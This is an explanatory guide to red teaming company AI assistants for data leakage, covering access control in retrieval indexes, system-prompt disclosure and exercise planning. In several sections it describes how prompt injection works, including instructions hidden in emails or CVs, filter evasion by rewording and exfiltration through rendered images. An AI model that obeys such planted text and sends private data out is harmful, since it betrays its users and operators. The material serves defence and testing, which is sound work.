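# Red teaming to limit data leakage in generative AI deployments: testing and tuning prompt filters, access controls and output checks

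## How a generative AI deployment guards its data

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Companies connect a model to their own records, usually email, shared documents and databases, so that it can answer questions about their business. A deployment is the model together with the prompts, data sources, tools, filters and interface through which people use it. Data leakage occurs when information in a deployment reaches a person or system not entitled to it, with or without an attack. Red teaming is authorised testing in which people or programs act as attackers or careless users to find such leaks.

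The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes lists of the most serious software risks. Its 2026 list for language-model applications ranks sensitive information disclosure second, behind prompt injection, which is text that makes a model depart from its operator's instructions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, practitioners' opinion of the disclosure risk closely matches the record of real incidents.

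### One request, from login to display

Suppose a manufacturing firm runs an assistant that answers staff questions using their email and shared documents. A purchasing employee asks when a supplier promised to deliver a batch of pumps. The question passes through seven stages, and no single stage has all the information needed to make a correct decision about the data.

The employee first logs in. The login service checks the account, and perhaps the device, and gives the application a record of who is asking. It doesn't handle questions or documents, so the login protects data only if later stages use that record. If the assistant fetches files through its own powerful account, the employee's login doesn't limit what it can retrieve. Microsoft's cloud security benchmark recommends giving an agent (a model that acts through tools) a separate identity with narrow permissions and short-lived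 access tokens. This limits the damage but doesn't by itself apply the employee's permissions to the search.

The next safeguard is the prompt filter, which checks text before the model acts on it. Some filters apply fixed rules, such as a list of banned phrases, while others use a classifier, a model trained to label text as acceptable or suspicious. Both kinds check only wording, so they can't tell whether a polite request for the board's salaries came from the finance director or a trainee. Wording is also easy to change, and *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) describes attackers who alter scripts, word boundaries or language to get the same meaning past a filter. A filter that runs only on the employee's message also misses anything in the emails and documents, because the application has not fetched them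 yet.

Most company assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the application searches the firm's records for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input before it answers. Access control protects these records with rules, enforced outside the model, that determine which users or programs may read or change which data. It can use the employee's identity and each document's permission list, and it doesn't have to interpret language. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang want it applied before the search wherever possible, so that documents the employee cannot open have no influence on the results. But access control enforces permissions even when they are wrong, such as when someone has shared a folder with the whole company by mistake. It also doesn't check the content of permitted documents. Anyone can email the employee, and because the employee is allowed to read the email,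 access control will correctly let it through to the model.

The application now combines the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, with the employee's question, the supplier's emails and a contract. The safeguards at this stage are the model's training and the wording of the input. Developers train models to give the operator's instructions priority. Operators add sentences telling the model to treat fetched text as material, not as instructions, and sometimes put markers around that text, a technique known as spotlighting. The model receives more of the private text than any earlier filter, but it has no permission list and cannot reliably limit a sentence to the authority of the person who wrote it.

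If the question needs more than the fetched text, the model can propose a tool call, which is a structured request to do something like look up an order or send a message. Ordinary program code carries out the call, and it can refuse after checking the tool's name, the employee's permissions or the recipient's address. These checks are deterministic, meaning the same input always gets the same decision, and Hashemi Natanzi and Tang prefer them wherever code can express the rule. However, the code usually has no information about why the call was proposed. Unless the application tracks which text influenced each proposal, a proposal to send the contract to an outside address looks the same whether it came from the employee's request or a line in an email. Microsoft recommends that a person approve critical actions first, but it also warns about reviewer fatigue. Approval also gives little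 protection if the preview hides the data that will be sent.

The answer then goes through an output check before the application shows it, renders it or passes it to another system. The check can search the full text for card numbers, passwords or stretches of the system prompt. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), describes checks that compare the answer with the system prompt, looking for a particular phrase or shared runs of words, but adds that such defences still lack rigorous proof. Text matching does not catch confidential information, such as a supplier's discount, that the answer paraphrases in an ordinary sentence. The check also cannot stop an email that a tool sent at an earlier step.

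Displaying a model's output can leak data. Browsers and chat windows turn text into links and images, and loading an image means contacting the server that holds it. NIST lists image rendering among the features that attackers may exploit to send data out. The interface can restrict which servers it contacts, but because this restriction only checks addresses, it doesn't prevent confidential text from being shown to the wrong reader.

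Logging runs alongside these controls and helps detect attacks, but it doesn't block them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C suggests logging tool calls and potentially the model's full input and output. An attacker will probably have to refine the attack, and the failed tool calls may reveal it early.

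### Four kinds of leakage

The simplest kind of data leak occurs when a user, without any trickery, reads a document they have no right to read. For example, a trainee asks what managers earn, retrieval finds a payroll sheet, and the assistant answers from it. Access control has failed here, and the fix is to correct the document's permissions or the way retrieval applies them.

A second kind of leak is disclosure of the system prompt or a credential inside it. Prompts can be easy to extract. NIST cites research in which a small fixed set of queries recovered more than 60% of prompts for certain pairs of model and dataset. The harm depends on what the prompt contains, and leaking a database password is much worse than leaking general guidance about tone. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises operators not to treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control. One of its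 examples is a bank's chatbot whose prompt states the daily transaction limit. By OWASP's reasoning, relying on the model to enforce that limit is a worse fault than disclosing it. In 2026 OWASP widened the entry to "hidden context exposure", which also covers developer instructions, policy information and the tool descriptions the model receives, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. The fix for all of these is to keep credentials where the model cannot reach them and to enforce limits in code.

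An outsider can also cause a leak by planting instructions in content that the model will read. The model, acting with an employee's permissions, then sends private data out. NIST gives the example of a model in an email program that forwards messages to an attacker's inbox. The control on outbound actions has failed in such a case, even though every permission may be correct. The fix is to remove the outbound route, or to require that a rule or a person approve each use of it.

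The remaining kind of leak comes from the model itself, which can repeat text it memorised in training. According to NIST, Carlini and colleagues first demonstrated this in generative language models by inserting artificial, easily recognised strings into training data and then extracting them. Later work found that larger models are more likely to reproduce training text exactly, and that extraction works better the more information the attacker already has. A firm that rents a model can do little about the model's training data. That data won't include the firm's own contracts unless somebody supplied them, as happens when a firm fine-tunes a model by training it further on the firm's own records.

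Unauthorised reading, prompt disclosure and planted instructions depend mostly on how an organisation has set up its deployment, so it can fix what a red team finds without retraining the model. This makes them the main concern when a red team tests a company assistant. They need separate fixes. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that a defence against memorisation does nothing about retrieval that is too permissive, and that access control on documents does not protect a secret written into the system prompt.

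### Why the model cannot be the boundary

Prompt injection is the main reason a deployment can't simply tell the model what is confidential and let it decide what to reveal. In direct prompt injection, a user writes a message to make the model depart from the operator's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, someone who may never use the assistant puts instructions in content that the model reads, such as an email or web page. A direct attack is by the user against the operator, whereas an indirect one often harms the user.

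Both work because the model receives instructions and data together as one sequence of tokens (short pieces of text), from which it predicts the next token. The system prompt, the question about pumps and the supplier's email are all parts of that sequence. According to NIST, generative models "combine the data and instruction channels", so anyone who can write to the data can try to steer the model.

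Prompt injection looks similar to SQL injection, in which text that an attacker types into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep commands and data apart so that the database never interprets the data as a command. David C argues in a blog post that language models may never have an equivalent fix, because they have no underlying distinction between the two. In the post's example, a recruitment system asks a model to score CVs, one of which contains a hidden sentence telling the model to approve the candidate. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a privileged program that a less privileged party manages to use for its own ends. Ordinary confused deputies can be repaired, but the post describes language models as "inherently confusable".

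Training models to rank instructions by source makes prompt injection harder, and so does marking off untrusted text. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP's 2026 report acknowledges that prompt injection would not make the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database. That is plausible, but the count would be just as low if few attackers were trying, and we can't tell from the count which explanation is right. A safeguard that usually works is still not a security boundary, because an attacker who can send a hundred emails needs only one of them to succeed.

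In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) draw on the Microsoft AI red team's tests of more than 100 products. They write that one must assume a model given untrusted input will produce arbitrary output, and that it will output any private information the input also includes. This is a design rule and not a measured rate; an assistant asked to summarise a supplier's email will usually do only that. Designers can use the rule to focus on what is in the input, who else could have written part of it, and where the output can go, rather than on the model's good behaviour.

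The purchasing assistant may take the contract and the outsider's email in the same input if nothing the model produces can reach the outsider. Once the assistant can also send messages, the two should not share an input, at least without a check in between. David C repeats a version of this rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, in which a model that processes information from a party has its privileges reduced to those of that party. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then lose every tool that the firm would not give a stranger. This is a real drawback, since replying to suppliers may be half of what the firm wanted the assistant for. If a firm can accept neither this drawback nor the remaining risk, David C advises that the task may not suit a language model.

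### How red teaming differs from other tests

Penetration testing is an authorised attempt to break into software, networks or accounts, typically through flaws such as an outdated component or a missing permission check. Red teaming a deployment overlaps with it but also tests the model's behaviour, and a tester may play a careless employee as well as an intruder. Neither can replace the other. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a video-processing AI application in which an outdated component let a malicious file reach internal resources; the developers updated the component and isolated it. They also cite a flaw that let an eavesdropper use token lengths to reconstruct encrypted answers from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot, a data leak that testing prompts would not have found.

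Benchmarking runs a model or system through a common set of tasks and scores the results, which makes models easy to compare. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes automated benchmarks as particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but notes that they cannot meet every objective. A benchmark tests only for failures its makers thought of, and it has no access to this firm's folders, permissions and tools. Red teaming takes more human effort, but it looks for failures in that particular setting. Red teams still automate much of their work, and the failures they find can be added to later benchmarks.

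Routine quality tests check whether the system does its job. GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* explains that in a NIST evaluation programme, model testing assesses whether a system performs as advertised, while red teaming probes adversarial or malicious use. A quality test of the purchasing assistant would check that it finds the right email and quotes the right delivery date. The assistant could pass every such test and still give the same correct answer to somebody who shouldn't have it. Quality tests are still necessary after red teaming, because a filter that blocks attacks may also block legitimate questions, such as the one about pumps.

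## Planning a red-team exercise for data leakage

Before anyone tests an assistant for data leakage, the organisation has to decide which data must not leave and who must not see it. It then decides whom the testers will imitate, what they may know, where they may test, what will count as a finding and who will fix it. Published work on AI red teaming contains little about this planning. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) drew on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about conventional cybersecurity red teams, and none of the AI papers described a stage before testing began. Some of those teams may have planned but not reported it.

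OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) is a general handbook, and OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* project has since released a more hands-on manual. According to NeuralTrust (2026), a security vendor that contributed to it, the manual opens with a planning phase in which teams set objectives, bring together the skills they need and agree on rules.

### Starting from the leak

Bullwinkel and colleagues reported in January 2025 that Microsoft's red team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. They break each finding into five parts: the system tested, the actor the testers imitated, the techniques they used, the weakness that made the failure possible, and the impact.

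When the trainee asks the manufacturing firm's assistant about managers' pay, it answers from the payroll sheet. The system is the assistant with its document search, the actor is an ordinary employee, and the technique is a plain question. The weakness is a folder that someone shared with the whole company, and the impact is that a trainee has read other people's salaries. Recording the weakness separately from the technique helps with the repair, because a filter that blocked the trainee's wording would leave the folder open to anyone who rephrased the question.

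Bullwinkel and colleagues advise planners to start from the impact and work back to the ways an attacker could cause it, rather than start from a list of attacks. They write as practitioners and report selected cases without failure rates, so a firm can use their method but can't estimate from their cases how often its own assistant will leak data.

For data leakage, starting from the impact means listing each kind of data with a person or system that must not receive it. The word "confidential" is too vague for this because it doesn't specify who may see the data. For example, a buyer in the purchasing department needs to see a supplier's discount, but a rival supplier must never see it, and most of the firm's engineers have no reason to. The recipient can also be a system, such as an outside web server that a chat window contacts to load an image, or a log that more people can open than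 the original document.

OWASP (2025) suggests choosing what to test based on business impact, giving priority to applications that handle sensitive data or guide important actions, and asking the system's owners what matters most. It also repeats NIST's advice to decide which stage of the system's life cycle the exercise covers, and whether the risk lies in the model, the infrastructure or the wider ecosystem. A firm that has already deployed an assistant built on a rented model would concentrate on its own documents, tools and settings.

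### Choosing whom to imitate

One pair may need several tests, because people reach the same data by different routes. An outsider without an account can only put text where the assistant will read it, for example by emailing the purchasing department. An ordinary employee has a login and some legitimate access. A careless user means no harm, but may paste a customer list into a question or forward an answer without reading it properly. The actor in Microsoft's five-part description can likewise be an innocent user or a hostile one.

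Red-team plans can easily overlook the risk from employees. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) cites research in which most AI experts failed to consider insider risks. That would be a serious gap for a company assistant, since every employee can log in. OWASP's guide mentions a set of Microsoft Copilot exploits, presented at the Black Hat security conference in 2024, that mostly took advantage of weak search permissions rather than flaws in the model.

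Sinha and colleagues want red teams to write an explicit threat model that describes the attacker's goals, resources and usual methods. They criticise AI red teams for concentrating on the model and ignoring easier routes to the same end. This fits Microsoft's experience, in which simple methods often worked as well as elaborate ones that require access to the model's internals. A first exercise should therefore start with plain questions and folders with poorly set sharing permissions, and leave more elaborate attacks for later.

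Trying attack strategies already documented online takes little effort, and it's the only way to find out whether engineers have fixed them. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it. One recalled a manager telling testers to use their imaginations instead, because engineers would already have fixed any documented strategy.

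### What the testers may know

In black-box testing, the testers get only what an outsider or normal user would have. Grey-box testers also receive some internal information, such as the system prompt or a diagram of the data sources. In an assumed-breach test, the testers start with something an attacker would have to steal, often an employee's account. OWASP warns that black-box testing does not suit every deployment, and that a grey-box or assumed-breach test may give more useful results when an assistant is deeply integrated into business processes.

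Hiding the safeguards from the testers shows how much an outsider could work out unaided and how long it would take. But if a black-box team spends a week and finds nothing, the firm can't easily tell whether the safeguards held or the testers never reached them. Disclosing the safeguards makes a clean result more informative. It is also realistic when the attacker might be an employee who can read the internal documentation.

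Giving testers documentation can also narrow their search. One of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed said that testers who knew how their colleagues had trained a model looked for faults along the same lines and became less creative. A firm with two testers could have one start without documentation, then give both the full set partway through.

The firm must also decide how much to tell its defenders about the exercise. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for AI laboratories that face very capable attackers, calls for rules on when testers may work without the security team's knowledge, to test detection realistically. An ordinary company can do the same on a smaller scale. To learn whether anyone would notice a trainee's account reading 300 contracts in an hour, it must keep the date from the staff who watch the alerts. Someone senior must know the date, or the security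 team may shut down the assistant in response to the test.

The wording of a red-team brief can change what testers find. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found briefs ranging from a single line to several hundred words. They then gave an AI attacker 45 versions of the instructions and ran 22,500 simulated attacks on five models. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% when they didn't. The success rate was lower when the instructions defined harm explicitly (15.1%) than when they didn't (18.7%). Changing the kind of harm named in the brief typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as changing the target model (1.31).

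In those attacks, a program tried to elicit harmful content, not company data. The examples and definitions also came bundled with five source templates, whose other features may explain part of the difference. The percentages therefore don't transfer to a purchasing assistant, but the general lesson probably does: a brief that mentions only payroll will mostly produce findings about payroll. Feffer and colleagues want teams to disclose or at least describe their instructions along with the results.

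### Live system or copy, real data or marker records

OWASP's *AI security testing* advises testers to use the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as the live system, and to send their inputs through the application's normal interface so that the filters process them. A copy of the system can meet most of these conditions, but permissions are hard to reproduce because they build up over years of people sharing files in a hurry. A newly built copy tends to have tidier permissions, so it may lack the mistake that would expose a payroll sheet in the live system.

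The live system has those mistakes, but any emails sent during testing there would reach real suppliers. One sensible approach is to use the copy for any test that sends, changes or deletes data, and the live system only for asking questions, from test accounts with the same permissions as a typical trainee or buyer.

Marker records reduce the need for real data in either place. A marker record is a harmless, unique piece of invented data that testers plant so that they can recognise it if it leaks. The HR folder might contain an invented employee with an invented salary, and a contract might include a discount that no supplier has ever offered. If the invented employee turns up in an answer to a trainee, the testers know where the information came from, and nobody has lost any privacy. Each folder and permission level needs its own marker so that the testers can trace a leak to its source.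 Researchers have put similar artificial strings into training data to study memorisation.

Markers also make automated testing easier. OWASP recommends pairing each test input with a way of detecting success, such as a search pattern, and a unique string is about the simplest thing to search for. But an exact search will miss a paraphrased marker, such as a discount of 18.37% that the assistant describes as "a bit under a fifth". OWASP accepts that some failures need a generative model or a person to judge them, so the plan should include time for somebody to read a sample of the answers.

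A marker must also resemble the records around it. A nonsense word in an otherwise empty file may never come up in a search, and an output check that looks for card numbers won't detect a marker in a different format. Markers can't be used to test folders that don't contain one, but the firm's administrators can list the actual permissions on those folders without opening any documents. Someone also has to remove the markers after the exercise, or the assistant may give staff false information from them, such as a supplier discount that doesn't exist.

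### Authorisation, exposed data and the stop rule

Testers need written permission before they start because their activity looks just like an attacker's. Cybersecurity teams record this permission in the rules of engagement. According to Sinha and colleagues, this document defines the scope, threat model, rules and legal position, sets red lines to prevent accidental losses, and specifies when testers may disclose their findings. OWASP adds approved tools, data handling, emergency procedures and the ability to roll the system back, and calls for the scope to state which areas and activities are off limits.

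The firm can only authorise tests on what it controls, and the model and servers usually belong to other companies. Sinha and colleagues point out that the usage policies of leading model providers often don't protect good-faith security research. Feffer and colleagues asked several companies for permission to test their closed models, received no reply, and left those models out. A paying customer should have a better chance of getting permission than a university, particularly if it asks before signing the contract.

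Even with markers, testers on a live system will probably see real confidential data eventually. The plan should say where they may store it, who may look at it and when they must delete it. One screenshot with the figures blacked out is normally enough to prove that a trainee can open the payroll sheet. Copying the whole sheet would create a second leak without proving anything more. The plan should also cover the test tools, because a team that sends the assistant's answers to an outside model for scoring is passing the firm's data to another supplier.

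A stop rule lists the events that end testing immediately, such as real personal data leaving the firm, a message reaching a real supplier, or signs of a genuine intruder. It also names who can stop the test. Writing the rule beforehand matters because managers may want to stop for other reasons. An interviewee in Ren and colleagues' study described a test of weather-prediction software in which his team got into the underlying system and paused its sensors. He said leadership was furious, ordered the attacks to stop and wanted the defenders to win. A written rule won't prevent such an order, but it makes clear that the order departs from what everyone agreed.

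### What counts as a finding, and who fixes it

Suppose the document search passes the payroll sheet to the model in response to the trainee's question, and the model declines to reveal it. OWASP counts this as a failed test because the data has already crossed the boundary that the permissions should enforce. A firm might treat the failure as less urgent than one where a salary appears on the trainee's screen, but it should still record it, since only the model's refusal kept the trainee from seeing the salaries.

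Models can give different answers to the same question, so OWASP asks testers to report how to reproduce a failure and how often it occurred, instead of a single pass or fail. Its guide gives the example of an input that works only after 15 attempts, which testers should still flag. A team can open a finding after one success, then use the frequency to help rank it. OWASP adds that teams shouldn't dismiss a failure with serious consequences just because it is rare.

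The firm also has to decide which successful attacks it could accept. OWASP suggests removing these attacks but keeping them on file in case the organisation's circumstances or appetite for risk change. An attack that reveals the purchasing assistant's instructions about tone could be one of them.

At Microsoft, the red team finds the failures and the product teams fix them, so nobody has to assess their own work. OWASP's guide likewise leaves most repairs to the defending side. Sinha and colleagues still expect testers to demonstrate the weakness and argue fairly for its seriousness, and the host organisation to work with them on the remedy. *AI Security Priorities* calls for clear accountability for repairs and a protocol for retesting.

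Several of the organisations that Ren and colleagues studied gave attack and defence to the same people, and one safety researcher described designing tests, running them and suggesting improvements as a single job. That may be unavoidable in a small firm, but pressure on the testers is more worrying. One interviewee described a government project in which six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers. He recalled his boss hinting, on the fifth day of testing, that the testers should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later.

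Eleven interviewees said that testing began only after developers had built the software, and four said it took place just before release, when a serious problem is most expensive to fix. The interviewees came from professional networks and the study focused on harm to users from AI-generated content, so it can't show how common late testing is for data leakage. Even so, a plan to guard against it should assign each kind of weakness to a named person who will fix it by a set date, and the testers should report to somebody who isn't responsible for launching the product.

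### Minimum coverage, and who does the testing

A red-team exercise may find nothing because the testing was too limited. Minimum coverage criteria, agreed before testing starts, list what the testers must try and how thoroughly. For an assistant that searches documents, OWASP says the list should specify the document sources, the search settings, the permission boundaries and the scale of testing. For one that uses tools, the list should also cover the layers of the system, the depth of testing at each layer and the number of test inputs.

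The report lists whatever the testers didn't reach. OWASP applies this rule to ingestion paths, the routes by which documents enter the search index: "an untested ingestion path is a finding, not an assumption of safety". People tend to assume that anything a report doesn't mention has passed, and an entry marked "untested" prevents that. But nobody can test everything, and fifty untested items could distract readers from the three leaks that need fixing today. Ranking the untested items by the value of the data behind them would help.

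Planners can draw up the list as a grid. Four kinds of data, three actors and three routes out of the system make 36 combinations. The planners can cross out the impossible ones, mark those that the testers must try, and report the rest as untested. OWASP also advises checking first that each safeguard works in normal use. Otherwise, testers could conclude that an attack had beaten a filter that was actually switched off.

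Working through such a grid by hand is slow. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) describes manual red teaming as costly, hard to scale and prone to missing some lines of attack. A program can submit the same question from forty accounts overnight and repeat the test after every change. Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that automation let them test more widely, though they still regard human judgement as essential.

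People are better at designing the tests and recognising a leak that fits no pattern, such as an answer that reveals a planned redundancy without naming anyone. They also know what a buyer would ask. Srivastava and colleagues warn that tests must suit the application, because a success rate from questions outside banking would be misleading for a bank's chatbot.

Of the 15 red teamers in Ren and colleagues' study, 11 had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on them, and interviewees described the tools as inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. Models have improved a lot since those interviews appeared in 2025, so the complaint about accuracy may be out of date. The complaint about fit will probably last longer, because a ready-made tool isn't designed around a particular firm's folders. One interviewee found a useful compromise in which people supplied a good test item and ChatGPT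 rewrote it in many forms.

The plan should also include longer conversations. OWASP warns that a model's restraint may hold on the first turn of a conversation and fail by the tenth. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or reuse collections of test prompts, and 19 of them worked only with single exchanges. Most were doctoral students and the study excluded security exploits, so it is weak evidence about companies. But a firm that downloads such a collection should check whether it includes longer conversations.

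### A plan for the purchasing assistant

The plan below is for the invented manufacturing firm, whose assistant can search staff email and shared documents, look up orders and send messages. The numbers are also invented.

| Decision | Entry |
|---|---|
| Data that must not leave | Salaries; supplier prices; passwords and access keys; customers' contact details |
| Who must not receive it | Salaries: anyone outside HR and payroll. Supplier prices: other suppliers, and staff outside purchasing and finance. Passwords and keys: every user of the assistant. Customer details: anyone outside the firm |
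| Actors | An outsider who can email the purchasing department; a trainee with a normal account; a buyer who forwards answers without checking them |
| Testers' knowledge | One of two testers works without documentation for three days. Both then receive the system prompt, filter settings, tool list and map of data sources |
| Defenders' knowledge | The head of security knows the dates. The staff who monitor alerts do not |
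| Place | A copy with the live configuration for anything that sends or changes data. The live system for questions only, from test accounts |
| Data | 24 marker records, one for each combination of folder group and permission level. No real payroll data in the copy. Administrators list the live permissions separately |
| Authorisation | The managing director signs. The model supplier and hosting company agree in writing. Suppliers' own systems and employees' private accounts are off limits |
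| Real data exposed | Testers keep one redacted screenshot in an encrypted folder that two named people can open, and delete it 30 days after the repair. No answers go to an outside model for scoring |
| Stop rule | Testing ends at once if real personal data leaves the firm, a real supplier receives a message, or anyone suspects a genuine intruder. Either tester or the head of security can call a halt |
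| What counts as a finding | A marker or real restricted data reaches a forbidden recipient, or enters the model's input during that person's session, in at least one of 20 runs |
| Who fixes it | Folder permissions: the file administrator. Search and tools: the application team. Filters: the security team. The testers report to the finance director |
| Minimum coverage | Every pair of data and forbidden recipient, tried with each actor who could plausibly cause the leak; at least ten conversations of ten turns or more |
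| People and tools | People design the tests, hold the long conversations and read a tenth of all answers. A program repeats the tests and searches for markers |
| Untested, to report as findings | Scanned attachments; the mobile app; questions in languages other than English |

Live questioning is the part of the plan most likely to meet objections, because a tester might read a real salary. If the firm drops it, the administrators' list will still show who can open each folder, but not whether the assistant's search respects those permissions on the live system. The firm would then have to list that question as untested. Scanned attachments are already listed as untested because the test copy has no text-recognition service. If suppliers send many of their contracts as scans, the firm should probably add the service to the copy before testing starts.

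## Testing access controls on documents and tools

When a trainee at the manufacturing firm tries to open a restricted folder, the document store checks the trainee's permissions and denies access. The firm's assistant instead searches an index, a separate copy of the firm's documents cut into short passages, which has only the permissions that somebody arranged to copy over. A red team testing access control therefore has to trace how permissions, as well as documents, are copied into the index.

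### How a permission should travel

Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes a project for a customer with highly sensitive files in SharePoint, Microsoft's document store for companies. Permissions there pass down from site to folder to file unless someone overrides them. A search index has no such hierarchy, so the program that fills it must work out who can open each file and store that list with the file's text. The engineers recorded people and groups by permanent identifiers because names and email addresses change.

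Every passage needs its own copy of the list of permitted readers. Azure AI Search, a Microsoft service for building this kind of search, applies its permission filter to each index entry separately, so a passage that has lost its list can't reach the people allowed to read it.

When an employee asks a question, the application should send the search service the employee's access token, a digital credential that identifies the employee. In Microsoft's design, the service looks up the employee's groups and returns only passages whose lists include the employee or one of those groups. The filter has to run as part of the search. The engineers on the SharePoint project warn that if the application fetches everything and discards the forbidden passages afterwards, the data has already leaked to the application.

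AWS's *Document-level access controls* describes a similar design for Amazon Bedrock, except that Bedrock determines the employee's groups from membership data it copied earlier. An employee who changes department might therefore keep their old access until Bedrock next copies the data.

Any tool call should also carry the employee's identity. If a buyer asks the assistant to look up an order, the order system should receive the buyer's identity and apply the same permissions as if the buyer had logged in directly. RAND's *Access Controls* summarises OWASP's general advice, which is to refuse access by default, check permission on every request and apply least privilege. Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access its job requires.

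### Three ways to read too much

NVIDIA's red team has assessed dozens of AI applications. One of its most significant findings is that users can often read documents they shouldn't see. It commonly finds three causes: wrong permissions at the source, an index that doesn't reproduce those permissions, and delays in copying permission changes to the index. NVIDIA gives no counts, so a firm can't use the finding to decide which cause to look for first.

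The payroll sheet in the folder open to the whole company has the wrong permissions at the source, and the index copies them. In the conference talk *Practical LLM Security*, Harang (2024), a security architect at NVIDIA, blamed the combination of good search and poorly managed permissions, saying that "people are terrible at setting and maintaining permissions".

The mistake usually predates the assistant, but it mattered less when finding the sheet might have taken hours of browsing. In *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, John (2026) quotes Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, who argues that permission systems relied on friction to deter curious people, and that agents "don't get frustrated or tired". Zenity sells monitoring for agents, so Bargury has a reason to stress the danger. But John reports that Microsoft, which has the opposite interest,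 also calls oversharing one of the most common risks when companies introduce Copilot, its workplace assistant.

The lasting fix is to correct the folder's permissions. Harang suggests using the assistant itself to find badly secured documents, and removing messy sources from the search until someone cleans them up. Microsoft sells a setting that hides whole SharePoint sites from Copilot, but this hides the harmless documents along with the sensitive ones. If the payroll sheet shares a site with the holiday rota, nobody can ask the assistant about holidays. The folder also remains open to anyone who browses to it.

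An index can expose documents even when the source's permissions are correct. An indexing program must be able to read whatever it indexes, and the easiest way to allow this is to give it a token that can read everything. Microsoft's engineers describe this as a common anti-pattern, because one such permission opens every SharePoint site in the company. NVIDIA often finds that an index has lost the source's permissions because the program's token was too broad. For example, the program can copy the finance director's files into the index without recording who else may read them. A wrong setting can have the same effect. Microsoft's connectors, which bring data from other systems into Copilot's search, can be set either to respect the source's permissions or to make the data visible to everyone in the organisation.

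An application can also omit the user's identity when it queries the search service. Two preview versions of Azure AI Search from 2025 returned every document to an application that sent a valid service key but no user token. According to Microsoft, the service has withheld protected documents in such cases since November 2025. Testers should still try a search with no user token, because other products, or a firm's own code, may behave like the older versions.

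The published fix is to narrow the indexing program's token. On the SharePoint project, the program started with no access, and administrators granted it access to one site at a time. This also limits the damage if someone steals the token. Administrators have to spend time approving sites, and the assistant can't answer from a site until they approve it. Within an approved site, the index still needs a permission list for each document, because the token doesn't separate what a finance clerk may read from what the finance director may read.

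Another approach is to run searches with each employee's own access. Topedia's *Self-Serve Sync Connectors in Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat (Preview)* describes connectors for the workplace tools Jira and Confluence. Employees sign in with their own credentials and can then search what they could already read. The drawback is that employees can't search a source through Copilot until they have connected it.

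Even a carefully built index may have incomplete permission lists. Azure AI Search accepts up to 1,000 permission entries for a SharePoint file, and Microsoft warns that it might not enforce entries beyond that limit. Its SharePoint indexer also doesn't support links shared with "anyone" or with everybody in the organisation. Testers can plant a marked document for each of these limits that applies to the firm's files.

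Delays in refreshing the index cause leaks when somebody loses access. Suppose HR removes an accountant from the payroll folder at nine in the morning and the index refreshes at midnight. The accountant can't open the folder, but can ask the assistant about salaries for another fifteen hours. On the SharePoint project, the customer knew about this delay and accepted a limit on it.

Faster synchronisation shortens the gap. According to Microsoft's *Support permission sync missed in incremental crawl* (2025), most Copilot connectors used to copy permissions once a day by default, during a full pass over the source. More frequent updates became generally available in July 2026, but they can still miss a change. In Azure AI Search, a new permission on a single file takes effect at the next indexing run, but Microsoft says the indexer doesn't automatically pick up a change to a parent site or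 folder. In the accountant's case, HR changed a folder, so an administrator would have to run a separate refresh. Refreshing more often also adds work for the indexing program and the document store.

For firms that need SharePoint's full permission rules, Microsoft recommends querying SharePoint directly at retrieval time instead of using a copied list. This avoids waiting for the index to update, but makes each answer depend on a second live system. Even the simpler check in Azure AI Search, which looks up the user's groups, can slow the first queries. If that check fails, the service returns an error and no results, which protects the data but means that a fault in the permission service can stop the assistant from answering. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) finds that access and privacy controls commonly reduce usefulness, speed or search quality somewhat.

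OWASP recommends testing for delay by restricting or deleting a source document and confirming that the change reaches both the index and any cache of earlier search results. Testers can time this with a marked document and compare the result with the delay the firm agreed to accept. They should restrict one document directly and another through its parent folder, since the two changes may take different routes.

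### Who can put text into the index

NVIDIA treats broad write access as a separate weakness. Anyone who knows the purchasing department's email address can add text to the material the assistant searches, even if they can't read any of it. NVIDIA says this is often an early step in an attack that later sends the user's own documents outside the firm. In one case from Harang's talk, an attacker silently shared a malicious Google document with the victim, which gave the victim's assistant access to it.

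NVIDIA suggests excluding external emails from the search, or keeping them separate from internal results. For shared documents, it proposes letting users choose whether to search their own files, colleagues' files or everything. For subjects such as HR policy, a company can set up an authoritative collection that few people can edit.

Microsoft is introducing a control of this kind for email. Its *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (2026) describes a setting, off by default, that stops Copilot from using messages sent from outside the organisation. The preview began in June 2026, and Microsoft has moved the general release from January to June 2027.

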